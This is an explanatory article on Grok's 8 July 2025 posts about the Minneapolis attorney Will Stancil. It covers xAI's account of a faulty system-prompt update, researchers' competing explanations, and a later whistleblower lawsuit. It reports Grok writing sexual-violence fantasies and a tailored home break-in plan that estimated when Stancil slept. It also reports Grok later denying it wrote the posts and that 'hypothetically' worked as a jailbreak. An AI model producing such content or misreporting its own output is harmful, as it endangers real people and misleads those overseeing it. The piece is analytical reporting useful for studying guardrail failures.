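# Grok's violent posts about Will Stancil, July 2025

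## What Grok posted about Will Stancil on 8 July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in 2025 also owned the social network X (formerly Twitter). On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok's public account on X answered many requests about Will Stancil, a Minneapolis man, with advice on breaking into his home and violent sexual fantasies about him. During the same hours, the account also praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off the account's replies by the end of the day.

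Stancil is an attorney who comments on urban planning, civil rights and politics. He ran for the Minnesota House of Representatives in 2024 and lost the Democratic primary. MPR News' *Social media AI bot targets Minneapolis attorney and liberal political commentator* (2025) reported that he had 100,000 followers on X. He was also known for arguing back at racist accounts, so many hostile people knew of him long before Grok posted about him.

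### The public Grok and the private one

Anyone on X can call up the @grok reply bot by typing "@grok" in a post, and the chatbot's answer appears as a public reply underneath. xAI (2025) listed fact-checking, news updates and humour among the usual reasons people use it. X also has a private Grok tab, where a user can talk to the chatbot without anyone else seeing the exchange.

Both run on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text comes from the open internet and includes abuse, so developers add guardrails: further training, written instructions and filters meant to keep the model from producing content such as calls to violence. The written instructions are called the system prompt, which the model receives before every user message. In the CNN story *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with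 AI chatbots*, Morrow and Eadicicco quoted the computing professor Mark Riedl on how this works. When a user asks for cute puppy names, the model receives a much longer text that begins with its name and instructions to be helpful, concise and polite. If a user asks for help with an assault and the guardrails work, the model declines, which is usually called a refusal.

In *No, Grok, No*, a blog post from the day after the episode, thezvi wrote that the public account's output differed a good deal from the private tab's, and that by all reports only the public account had gone wrong. xAI later confirmed that the problem had not affected its other Grok services. A company can give the same model different instructions in different places, which can lead to very different output.

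A bad answer in a private chat reaches only the person who asked for it, but a reply on X also reaches the man it describes, his followers and his enemies, and any of them can add another request beneath it. The reply bot also uses the earlier posts in a thread as input for its next reply, including any ugly ones.

### How 8 July unfolded

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk announced on X on Friday 4 July, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and told users to expect a difference. The update that xAI later blamed went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which was 1 a.m. on 8 July in Minnesota.

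Stancil said Grok had until then refused requests to describe violence against him. On 8 July he publicly asked it why it was now writing things for racist accounts that it would not have written two days earlier. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) also described the prompts as a kind the chatbot used to refuse. The evidence for the earlier refusals comes mostly from Stancil, though a sudden change is consistent with an overnight update.

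Know Your Meme's *Grok Will Stancil Rape Threats / Lawsuit* (2025) gives the fullest account of the order of events that day. It is an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes and logged the posts as they spread. Stancil had been pointing out the antisemitic turn in Grok's replies. A user asked Grok a hostile question about him, and he joined the thread to ask why its answers had begun to end with smug closing remarks. Someone else then shared the exchange, delighted that Stancil was losing an argument to a machine. Grok replied to that post too and asked who was next for a "roast".

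Users took up the offer and asked for roasts of Stancil, which over a long thread turned into suggestions that Grok was sexually assaulting him. Stancil posted screenshots and invited lawyers to get in touch. More than 27,000 people liked his post within a day. Later that Tuesday, a user asked Grok for a plan to break into Stancil's home at night. Grok supplied one and added to it when the user asked for more.

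*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, gives a different order, with the break-in request first and other users joining in afterwards. The encyclopedia's order is more likely. In *Grok's latest disturbing messages*, published in The Independent, Lubin wrote that users turned on Stancil after he had drawn attention to an earlier violent post. One of Grok's follow-up replies about the break-in also said that Stancil might sue, which he had already suggested when he shared the first screenshots.

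Sources also disagree on when Stancil responded to the break-in reply with a short post saying that it was now "lawyer time". TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* dated the post to Wednesday 9 July. Know Your Meme and Mediaite's *X User Threatens Lawsuit After Elon Musk’s ‘Grok’ AI Gives Step-by-Step Instructions* both date it to Tuesday, which is better supported. TheWrap may have confused the days because it was also reporting on a television interview that Stancil gave on Wednesday evening.

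### The kinds of post, and how many

Some of Grok's replies gave practical advice on getting into Stancil's home. Others described sexual assault, several with Grok as the attacker, and at least one described his murder. Users also asked how to dispose of his body without leaving traces, and Grok gave detailed instructions, according to MPR News.

In the break-in thread, Grok estimated when Stancil was likely to be asleep. Saeedy reported that it based the estimate on the pattern of his X posts over the previous 30 days. Unlike general information about how burglars work, which anyone can find elsewhere, the estimate was about a particular man. It turned the public times of his posts into something a person who meant him harm could use. Even if the estimate was wrong, a stranger acting on it would still have been at his door.

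Grok's replies in that thread included many disclaimers. According to screenshots reproduced by Mediaite, it opened its plan with the word "hypothetically", called a later answer fantasy, described both burglary and rape as serious crimes and told readers to "stay legal". The disclaimers did not change the advice, and a reader could ignore them and still use it. A defender of the bot could say that it was playing along with an obviously nasty joke and said so, and some of the people asking probably did mean it as a joke. But Grok identified the acts as crimes and still gave the help instead of refusing, which is arguably worse than if it had missed the point of the question.

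The number of posts is much less certain than their character. Nearly every account gives the figure as "hundreds", which comes from Stancil himself. He told The Minnesota Star Tribune that by the end of the day he had counted hundreds of violent replies. The same article also says he counted hundreds of users making the requests, and it does not reconcile the two counts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1198*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, also attributes the figure to him. He had reason to be upset and was counting while the posts were still arriving, at a volume that he told MPR News he "couldn't even keep up" with. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is best treated as an honest estimate from the person who was watching most closely. Only X, which holds the deleted posts, is likely to be able to check it.

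### The shutdown and the deletions

xAI gave the time at which it disabled the reply bot as about 3:13 p.m. Pacific, or 5:13 p.m. in Minnesota. That leaves roughly sixteen hours in which the bot could have written the posts under the faulty update. NPR had the text replies stopping by Tuesday afternoon, while Saeedy put the shutdown in the evening, as did Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Time zones probably account for most of this, because at 3:13 in California it was already past six in New York. There may be a real difference as well. NPR noticed two steps: the bot first stopped writing and answered only with pictures, and later the pictures stopped too. xAI's statement has a single time and nothing about a picture-only stage, so it is unclear which of the two steps 3:13 marks.

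That night the Grok account posted a notice that xAI was working to remove "inappropriate posts" and had taken action against hate speech. The notice did not mention Stancil or threats of violence. Lubin dated it to Wednesday, but Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), which quoted it, was timestamped 1:08 a.m. UTC on 9 July, or 8:08 p.m. on Tuesday in Minnesota.

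Many posts from the "roast" thread were gone by the next day, but Lubin found the break-in replies still online on Wednesday morning, after xAI had publicly promised a clean-up. They were later removed, and by the time The Advocate published *Elon Musk's Grok AI gave instructions how to rob and rape*, only screenshots of the reply with the break-in plan remained.

Much of the surviving record therefore consists of screenshots, many of them Stancil's own. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (Butler, 2025), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's blog, cites some of the replies from images kept on file because X was taking the originals down. In the same week, thezvi pointed out that a message to Grok can contain instructions invisible to other readers, so a screenshot of a reply may leave out part of what produced it. This leaves some doubt about exactly what users typed to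 get the Stancil posts, but very little about whether Grok wrote them, since reporters saw some of them live on X and xAI acknowledged that the bot had misbehaved that day.

Grok's own statements about the posts are weak evidence of what it wrote. When CNN asked about its statements on Stancil on 9 July, Grok replied, "I didn't threaten to rape Will Stancil or anyone else." Morrow and Eadicicco reported that it then attributed the posts to a broader problem and described itself as "a different iteration". According to The Advocate, Grok requested evidence that the incident had happened when asked about it on another occasion, and changed its answer when shown news coverage. On 8 July, it had also denied to Stancil that it had written things it had posted moments before.

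Grok's denial to CNN is evidence of how it responds to accusations, but has no bearing on what happened on 8 July. A chatbot can't reliably recall what it wrote in other conversations or inspect its own settings, so it produces a plausible answer. The denial may also have come from a different version of Grok than the one that wrote the posts, because xAI had switched off the public bot the day before CNN asked, while its other Grok services kept running.

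xAI meanwhile went ahead with the launch of its next model, Grok 4. Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) dated the release to 9 July, whereas Saeedy had Musk presenting it early on Thursday the 10th. An event that began late on Wednesday evening in California would satisfy both. Musk did not directly address the malfunction at the launch. The bot that had written about Stancil ran on the older model, Grok 3.

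### Minnesota in the summer of 2025

Grok's posts about Stancil appeared twenty-four days after a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband Mark in their home early on 14 June. The same man allegedly also attacked state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at their house that night, gravely injuring both, and investigators said he had visited the homes of two other lawmakers. Hortman and Stancil belonged to the same party, and he had run in 2024 for a seat in the chamber she once led. Stancil was used to abuse on X, but the attacks may have made these posts harder for local readers to dismiss as the site's ordinary nastiness.

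When Grok told strangers how to break into the home of Stancil, a Minnesota Democrat, at night and guessed when he would be asleep, people in the state had a very recent example of what such a visit could lead to. Stancil made the connection himself, telling The Minnesota Star Tribune that the people typing the questions unnerved him more than Grok did, because "some people are capable of extreme violence". Saeedy reported that the account that had asked for the break-in plan was gone from X by 10 July.

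## xAI's explanation

By 10 July, xAI had said very little publicly about why Grok wrote the posts. It had issued a three-sentence notice on the night of the shutdown, and Musk had made two short remarks. In a detailed account at the end of the week, xAI said that users had pushed Grok towards abuse and that a faulty update had made this unusually easy.

### The notice and Musk's remarks

PolitiFact reported that the notice appeared at about 7 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, within an hour of when xAI says it switched off the reply bot. In the notice, xAI promised to remove posts and said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The wording suggests a filter that would check each of the language model's draft replies and block any in a banned category before it reached the public account. xAI gave no details and did not answer when PolitiFact asked what steps it was taking.

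Even a good hate speech filter might have done little to protect Stancil. Hate speech usually means abuse of people for their race, religion or a similar trait, and a plan for breaking into someone's home may contain no such abuse.

In the notice's last sentence, which thezvi reproduced, xAI credited X's "millions of users" with helping it find places where the model's training could improve. By the weekend, the company was saying the fault lay entirely outside the model.

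On Wednesday 9 July, Musk replied "Exactly" to an X user who had argued that people had prompted the hate speech, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager to Please’*. He said that "Grok was too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, and that xAI was dealing with the problem. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) also dated the remark to Wednesday. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* placed it in the Grok 4 livestream instead, but most outlets quoted it as a post on X.

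"Too compliant" describes the Stancil posts better than some of the others from that day. Users plainly asked for the violent fantasies and the break-in plan, whereas Engadget reported that Grok had produced some of its Nazi references without any prompting. The remark does not explain why Grok had, by Stancil's account, refused such requests a few days earlier.

PC Gamer quoted a post Musk made soon afterward, in which he blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. In software, a regression is a fault that appears when an update breaks something that used to work. That would explain a sudden change, and xAI's longer statement makes essentially the same claim in more detail.

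### The faulty update

The Grok account posted the statement late on Friday night, American time, and most reports date it to 12 July. Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*, judged it to be an official company statement, not text generated by the chatbot, which makes it much better evidence than Grok's own denials. The statement opened with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

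xAI then traced the behaviour to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". "Upstream" means that the fault lay in the software that assembles the model's input, before the model began to write. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated this code, and the update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI called the code behind them "deprecated", a programmer's word for something that still exists but that people are supposed to have stopped using.

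According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours, until the shutdown at 3:13 p.m. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants on rogue X users* put the account's last public reply at 5:43 p.m. Pacific. The 3:13 shutdown therefore probably stopped Grok's written replies but not its pictures.

According to xAI, its staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. If "morning" means before noon in California, the bot kept answering the public for at least three more hours. xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage".

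The statement included the added text, which contained eleven instructions. Several are routine, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. Others set Grok's personality, telling it to be "maximally based", internet slang for stating opinions without caring who objects, and extremely skeptical of mainstream media. None mentions violence, crime or refusals. xAI's explanation therefore depends on fairly ordinary instructions about tone having had an unintended effect.

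An instruction that xAI did not blame, to present guesses as guesses and give reasons for them, may also have contributed. Grok did something similar when it used Stancil's posting pattern to estimate when he would be asleep. This may be a coincidence, since language models often explain their guesses without being told to.

### How xAI settled on three lines

xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which instructions had caused the abusive replies. In an ablation, engineers remove one instruction and rerun the bot on a thread that produced an abusive reply. If the abuse stops, and returns when they put the instruction back, that instruction is probably part of the cause.

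The method is sensible for this kind of fault, but engineers have to run each version repeatedly and compare how often it goes wrong, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Instructions can also cause harm only in combination, and there are 2,048 ways to keep or drop eleven instructions. xAI did not say how many of these it tried.

It blamed three lines:

- The offence line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
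- The tone line told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response".
- The engagement line began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

xAI did not assign a separate effect to each. It said that together they led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases for the sake of an engaging answer, and so to produce "unethical or controversial opinions". The engagement line is the obvious source of that effect, and the offence line would have removed one reason for holding back. xAI also said that the lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already drawn out of it, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

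xAI was more specific about the instruction about tone, which it said had made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts over "responding responsibly or refusing to respond to unsavory requests". This part of the statement is the most relevant to Stancil, because he noticed on 8 July that Grok had stopped refusing such requests.

### From a refusal to a compliant reply

Suppose a man is arguing on X with a group of people who dislike him. One insults him, another jokes about beating him up, and several more join in. Someone then tags Grok and asks it to describe an attack on him.

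Without the old instructions, the model receives the thread, the request and its normal system prompt. Its training has made refusal the most likely response to a joking request like this, even when the surrounding posts are nasty.

Adding the old instructions made a refusal a poor fit for the prompt. A polite refusal would not have matched the tone of a crude, excited thread, and it would have been too dull for the line about engagement. Reluctance to offend might still have held the model back, but the prompt described Grok as having none. A violent reply written as a joke satisfied all three lines. The model's training still discouraged such a reply, but on xAI's account the added lines were enough to outweigh it in some threads.

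Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next user asks for something worse, the model receives a conversation that already contains a violent post by Grok. Matching the tone now includes matching that post, which makes another compliant reply more likely. This is a plausible explanation of how the long "roast" thread about Stancil escalated. It explains the break-in plan less well, because practical advice involves more than a change of tone, though a bot that handled the request as part of the joke could also have produced the plan.

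Later research supports the general idea that copying users' tone can weaken the bot's guardrails. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving the reply bot between March and early October 2025. They found that users got past its guardrails simply by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. The data come from public threads, so posts that X deleted are probably missing, and the finding covers seven months and is not specific to the 16 hours of the faulty update.

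### The claim about the language model

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". If so, the model itself was the same on 8 July as it had been a few days earlier, and only the text it received had changed.

The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the problem was confined to the public bot. If retraining the model had caused it, the private tab should have shown signs of it too, provided that it ran on the same version.

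xAI's explanation is more plausible as an account of what triggered the posts than as a full account of why Grok could write them. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, Musk himself complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

### The remedies

xAI said that it had deleted the added instructions, removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", which normally means reorganising a program's code without changing what it is supposed to do. It then ran the bot on simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that the fault was gone. The company also reported adding new monitoring tools and further checks before release. Finally, it promised to publish the reply bot's new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

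The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quoted several of the revised instructions, which mostly concern political questions. Grok was to look for sources representing all sides and could disregard a user's attempt to force a partisan answer. A separate instruction from 6 July, which allowed well-supported "politically incorrect" claims, remained in place. The Decoder also reported that Grok was to avoid engaging directly with users when it detected manipulation or provocation. That might have helped in the threads about Stancil, but none of the quoted instructions addresses threats against a person.

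xAI continued to publish changes of this sort. When Grok 4 began picking up the name "MechaHitler" from web searches about its own surname, the company revised that model's prompt and put the new wording on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July.

### What xAI left out

In its 12 July statement, xAI wrote broadly of "extremist views", "hate speech" and "unsavory requests". It did not name Stancil or mention threats, sexual violence or advice on committing a crime against a named person. Musk's "too compliant" post did not name Stancil either. The apology to the "many" who had experienced Grok's behaviour presumably covers him, but the company did not say so.

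The omission also makes it harder to tell how well xAI's explanation applies to the posts about Stancil. The company said it had tested the repaired bot on threads like those that had caused the problem, but did not say whether any were about him. Its engineers may have studied the violent posts closely, or they may have focused on the antisemitic ones and assumed that the same three lines caused both.

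xAI published its conclusions without the data behind them. It did not release the test threads, the number of runs, or the rates at which Grok refused with and without each line. It also kept back the changed code and the logs of what the model had received before each reply about Stancil. Those logs would show how much of the input came from users, including any hidden text, and how much came from xAI.

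Outsiders could not have spotted the old instructions in advance. In May 2025, after an earlier malfunction, xAI said it would start publishing Grok's system prompts, according to The Verge's report *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the offence line never appeared in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. This may have an innocent explanation, since xAI could have removed the line before it began publishing.

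xAI's testing is similarly hard to judge. The company said it normally tests a new language model alone and then again as part of the reply bot, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. It did not say whether the update of 7 July had gone through those tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had released Grok 4 and earlier versions without publishing safety test results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results.

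On 21 July, members of Congress wrote to Musk about the missing tests. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) asked what xAI checked before updating Grok, whether it had followed a different process in July, and whether it had seen any warning signs. The letter requested written answers by 11 August. Its questions were about antisemitism and did not mention Stancil.

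## Stancil's response and the dispute over the cause

Stancil blamed Musk in an interview that the Minnesota television station KARE 11 aired on 9 July, three days before xAI published its account of the faulty update. He said that "Elon Musk made a policy decision about his product" and that the threats were the predictable result. Mediaite's *Local News Interviews Will Stancil About Elon Musk’s Grok* quoted the interview.

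Stancil argued that someone must have decided to loosen Grok's limits, because it had refused similar requests only days earlier. Speaking to MPR News, he compared Grok to a roller coaster whose builder takes the seat belts off one day, after which "it's completely predictable that someone's gonna get tossed out eventually".

The comparison is about foresight as well as intent. Anyone could predict that passengers would fall out, whether the owner deliberately removed the seat belts or a mechanic forgot to refit them. Even if xAI's explanation is entirely true, it answers only part of Stancil's complaint.

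Stancil was frightened less by Grok itself, which he dismissed to The Minnesota Star Tribune as "a robot", than by the "reciprocal relationship" he saw between the bot and a violent far-right community already on X. Each reply made those users want something more extreme, and he described "a feeding frenzy" with "a mob atmosphere". He also told MPR News that threats were different when they came from "the official product of the website".

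Stancil stayed on X anyway. He told the Star Tribune that the site had once been a place for "nice policy discussions" but had become a constant fight with some of the worst people imaginable. Politicians and journalists still spent a lot of time there, though, and he wanted to raise the alarm in front of them and be "the sand in the gears". Leaving would probably not have protected him much, because users can ask the reply bot about anyone, including people without an account.

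### Grok's answer about Musk's "tweaks"

When Stancil asked Grok on 8 July what had changed, it replied that "Elon's recent tweaks dialed back the woke filters" and that it could now go into "edgy" hypotheticals. KARE 11 repeated the reply in its story, according to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*. The reply is weak evidence for Stancil's view of who was to blame, although it reads like a confession.

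Grok could not inspect its own settings, either here or when it denied having written the posts. In his question, Stancil assumed that something had changed. Musk had announced an improved Grok four days earlier, and his complaints about "woke" chatbots were well known. Grok could have produced the same reply from the question and this public information, whether or not the reply was true.

Grok may still have been paraphrasing its prompt when it mentioned losing the "PC handcuffs" in its reply. The phrase resembles an instruction that xAI had published on 6 July, which allowed "politically incorrect" claims, and the line about offending people that xAI later blamed. But the model receives the same text whether an engineer added an instruction on purpose or a software fault did, so the reply can't be used to tell whether Stancil's explanation or xAI's is correct.

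### What outside researchers thought

Several researchers offered explanations that week. None of those who spoke to CNN had direct knowledge of xAI's methods. They commented before the company's statement of 12 July, so when they discussed the system prompt, they meant the published instruction of 6 July, not the old ones xAI later disclosed.

Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech computing professor, thought that this instruction could have been enough to cause the posts. A model trained on conspiracy forums retains the patterns of that writing. Riedl told Morrow and Eadicicco that the new wording "basically allowed the neural network to gain access" to these rarely used patterns. He said that added words often make very little difference, but sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

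Jesse Glass, lead researcher at the AI training company Decide AI, put more weight on the model's training. He said Grok's output suggested that xAI had trained it "disproportionately" on similar text. He also pointed to reinforcement learning, a method in which developers reward a model for the answers they want. Either could explain why Grok was able to write abuse fluently, but not why it started overnight, unless xAI had also just deployed a newly trained version.

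Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science and co-founder of the AI company Sentient, said that unblocking some content to make a chatbot more fun may change its behaviour in other ways, and that nobody understands these connections well. He told Saeedy that removing some guardrails can expose "the opinion of the whole internet". An instruction that xAI meant only to make Grok's political opinions blunter could therefore also have weakened some of its refusals, leading to the posts about Stancil.

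The main dissenter was Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who founded Twitter's applied sciences research team. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he doubted that the published prompt line was the cause. He would expect a company to prevent hateful output during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. At the very least, he would use a second model to censor hateful replies. He said that relying on a single prompt line to hold Grok back would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely.

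Messing was talking about hate speech, but his point applies equally to threats. A filter for plans to harm a named person could have stopped the break-in reply regardless of the system prompt. His diagnosis is less certain, because xAI later blamed several lines he had not seen, but his criticism of how xAI had built the bot is valid under every proposed explanation, including xAI's own.

### Accident or policy

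Musk had been trying to change Grok's politics. In June, the chatbot wrote to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and wrote that he was working on it. A few weeks later, xAI rewrote the bot's published instructions. According to Saeedy, the version uploaded on 6 July included a line that replies "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

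The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits, using a method described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, through xAI's interface for other companies' software. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, which in effect recreated earlier versions of the bot. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

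By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The leftward shift counts against the idea that Musk could set Grok's behaviour at will, and it supports Tyagi's point about side effects.

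The test is good evidence of a deliberate political policy, but it does little to explain why Grok stopped refusing violent requests, because the questions were about politics, not crime. The Times also appears to have worked from the prompts xAI had published, which never included the offence line. If so, its method could not have detected the fault xAI described.

The wording of the 6 July instruction also fits poorly with the posts about Stancil. It allowed claims that Grok could substantiate, but a violent fantasy is not a claim. Riedl's tipping point could explain how the instruction still led to the posts, but it would have to be unusually sensitive.

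The timing supports xAI's explanation. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video from a careers organisation that is openly worried about AI risk, compares Grok's replies to Polish users on two consecutive days. On Monday 7 July, with the new instruction already published, Grok gave neutral answers and did not adopt the users' provocative language. On Tuesday morning, Polish time, it joined in with obscene insults. The update that xAI blamed went live at 8 a.m. Polish time that day. A few examples chosen for a video can't prove xAI's explanation, but the instruction of 6 July alone does not easily explain a change on the 8th.

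xAI's treatment of the instruction is harder to read. The company deleted it on the night of 8 July, according to logs on GitHub that Saeedy cited. This might look like an admission, but 80,000 Hours says that xAI did not yet know about the old code when it shut the bot down. Removing the most recent suspicious line would have been a sensible precaution.

The permission soon reappeared. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted that xAI had removed it from Grok 3's instructions but gave Grok 4 the same permission. The Decoder dates its return to 15 July, when xAI revived an earlier prompt. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found it in Grok 4's instructions in mid-July. The two prompts may explain why some coverage of the 12 July apology described the line as still in place.

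xAI would hardly have kept this permission if its engineers believed that it had caused the posts. The problems that the company acknowledged with Grok 4 that month were also different: besides the searches for its surname, it had been consulting Musk's opinions. This is some evidence that the line was not enough on its own, though Grok 4 was a different model and xAI said it had added safeguards in the meantime.

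An accident is therefore the more likely explanation for what happened overnight. But someone at xAI had deliberately written the old instructions, which pushed Grok in much the same direction as the new one. By the company's account, the mistake was to bring back a policy it had dropped. The reason xAI dropped it matters, because if earlier tests had shown that the old instructions made Grok less likely to refuse requests, the company knew of the danger. Stancil's word "predictable" would then be fair, even though nobody chose to switch the instructions back on.

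The code's history would settle most of this, because it should show who wrote the old lines, when xAI retired them and what the 7 July update was meant to do. Dated refusals from Grok would also help. Stancil said on Tuesday that Grok would not have written such things "two days ago", which was Sunday 6 July, the day of the published instruction, so his recollection fits either cause. If Grok had refused to write about him late on Monday, that would show that the guardrails still worked with the new instruction in force.

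### Prompt or model

xAI's claim that the language model was not at fault seems to conflict with Musk's complaint, on the same day, about "garbage" in the foundation model. A foundation model is trained on a vast amount of text, and developers then build products on it.

The two statements explain different things. As 80,000 Hours paraphrases his remark, Musk was explaining why several hours of work on the system prompt had failed, not what had set off the posts of 8 July. He said every attempt to get rid of MechaHitler risked making Grok too "woke", and he blamed the training data when he could not find a prompt that produced the personality he wanted. By then the bot was back online and Grok 4 had come out, so he may have been talking about a different model from the one that wrote about Stancil.

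Still, Musk's remark implies that the model itself contributed to the posts, since a prompt can only bring out what a model is able to produce. He was conceding that Grok's training had left it with material that instructions could not reliably suppress, which is close to what Glass and Riedl had suggested.

Others suspected that xAI had also changed the model. Tangermann, in *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power*, cited a report by the technology outlet The Information, whose source had worked closely with Grok models and thought that the underlying model was probably sound but that a new version on X lacked some of the controls developers usually add after the first stage of training. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read thought it likely that a badly phrased prompt and new training data had both played a part. 80,000 Hours mentions "decent evidence" that xAI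 had quietly put a new reasoning model behind the bot over the preceding weekend, but does not describe it. The Star Tribune identified the model as an upgraded Grok 3.

Grok's behavior on 8 July counts against the idea that the controls were missing. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok at first refused when a user brought it into a conversation about Stancil and sexual assault, and complied only after some creative rewording. A model without post-training controls would have been unlikely to refuse at all. If Grok's training and instructions conflicted, one would expect it to refuse at first and soon comply.

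The Times test gives xAI's account some indirect support. Without the company's editorial instructions, the version of Grok sold to businesses gave much more neutral political answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Prompts evidently strongly influenced Grok's public behavior. But the test did not measure refusals, which should be much harder to shift than political slant.

Most plausibly, the prompt set off the posts and weak post-training allowed it to. xAI could confirm the prompt's role by publishing records of which model version answered on 7 and 8 July. Outsiders could test the role of post-training by giving the old instructions, which xAI has released, to other companies' models along with a hostile thread about an invented person, and counting the refusals. If those models mostly refused, the fault would lie largely in how xAI had trained Grok.

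### Users or company

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant" and open to manipulation, which placed much of the responsibility on the users prompting it. Users did ask for the violent posts, and some worked to get them. 80,000 Hours points out that the word "hypothetically" served as a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to bypass a model's safety training. Role play can do the same, and both have worked on models with far more safety training than Grok. Messing accepted that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" about this, because developers struggle to guard fully against jailbreaks, but he did not think manipulation explained everything Grok had posted.

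Blaming users does not explain why Grok began writing the violent posts about Stancil. By his account, racist accounts had made such requests before and Grok had refused. Their hostility was roughly constant, but Grok stopped refusing within a day or two. Adding "hypothetically" to a request is also a very simple trick, and a guardrail that fails against it offers little protection on a site where Stancil already had hundreds of committed enemies.

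The company had a well-known precedent. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X), and within 16 hours users had manipulated it into making racist and sexual posts. A developer that releases a bot to the same kind of users should expect similar behaviour from them.

Stancil blamed the users as well as Musk, and anyone who asks for a plan to attack a real man is responsible for asking, whatever Grok answers. But while heavy prompting explains how people found the weakness in Grok, it doesn't explain why Grok had it. X's logs could show how much the prompting and the weakness each contributed. Musk's account would be much stronger if users needed dozens of attempts to get one violent reply about Stancil, and would lose most of its force if most first attempts succeeded on 8 July after nearly all had failed the week before.

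### Devin Kim's allegations

A lawsuit by a former employee has since raised the question of how seriously xAI took such weaknesses. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. He also sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned xAI. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety, especially with Grok, "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms he asked for, then fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on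 safety.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kim repeated his criticisms before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported. He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called work on AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX official at the hearing said that she did not know about his dismissal.

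Kim is seeking damages, and the Reuters account does not connect his allegations to Stancil or to the events of July 2025. The allegations do cover the period of the posts, since Kim says he worked at xAI until two months afterward. 80,000 Hours found only two dedicated safety researchers at the company, which fits his description, though an outsider's count may miss people. However, xAI published a report in August 2025 on its safety testing of Grok 4, which included work with outside evaluators.

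If Kim is right, his account supports Stancil's claim that trouble with Grok was foreseeable, because Kim says he was warning about it as an insider. But Kim also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded those instructions, which weakens the idea that Musk himself chose to remove Grok's safeguards. Kim told the council that he had built systems used in training Grok, so he may know what xAI tested before it changed the reply bot that July, and whether anyone warned that its refusals might fail.

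## The legal action Stancil considered

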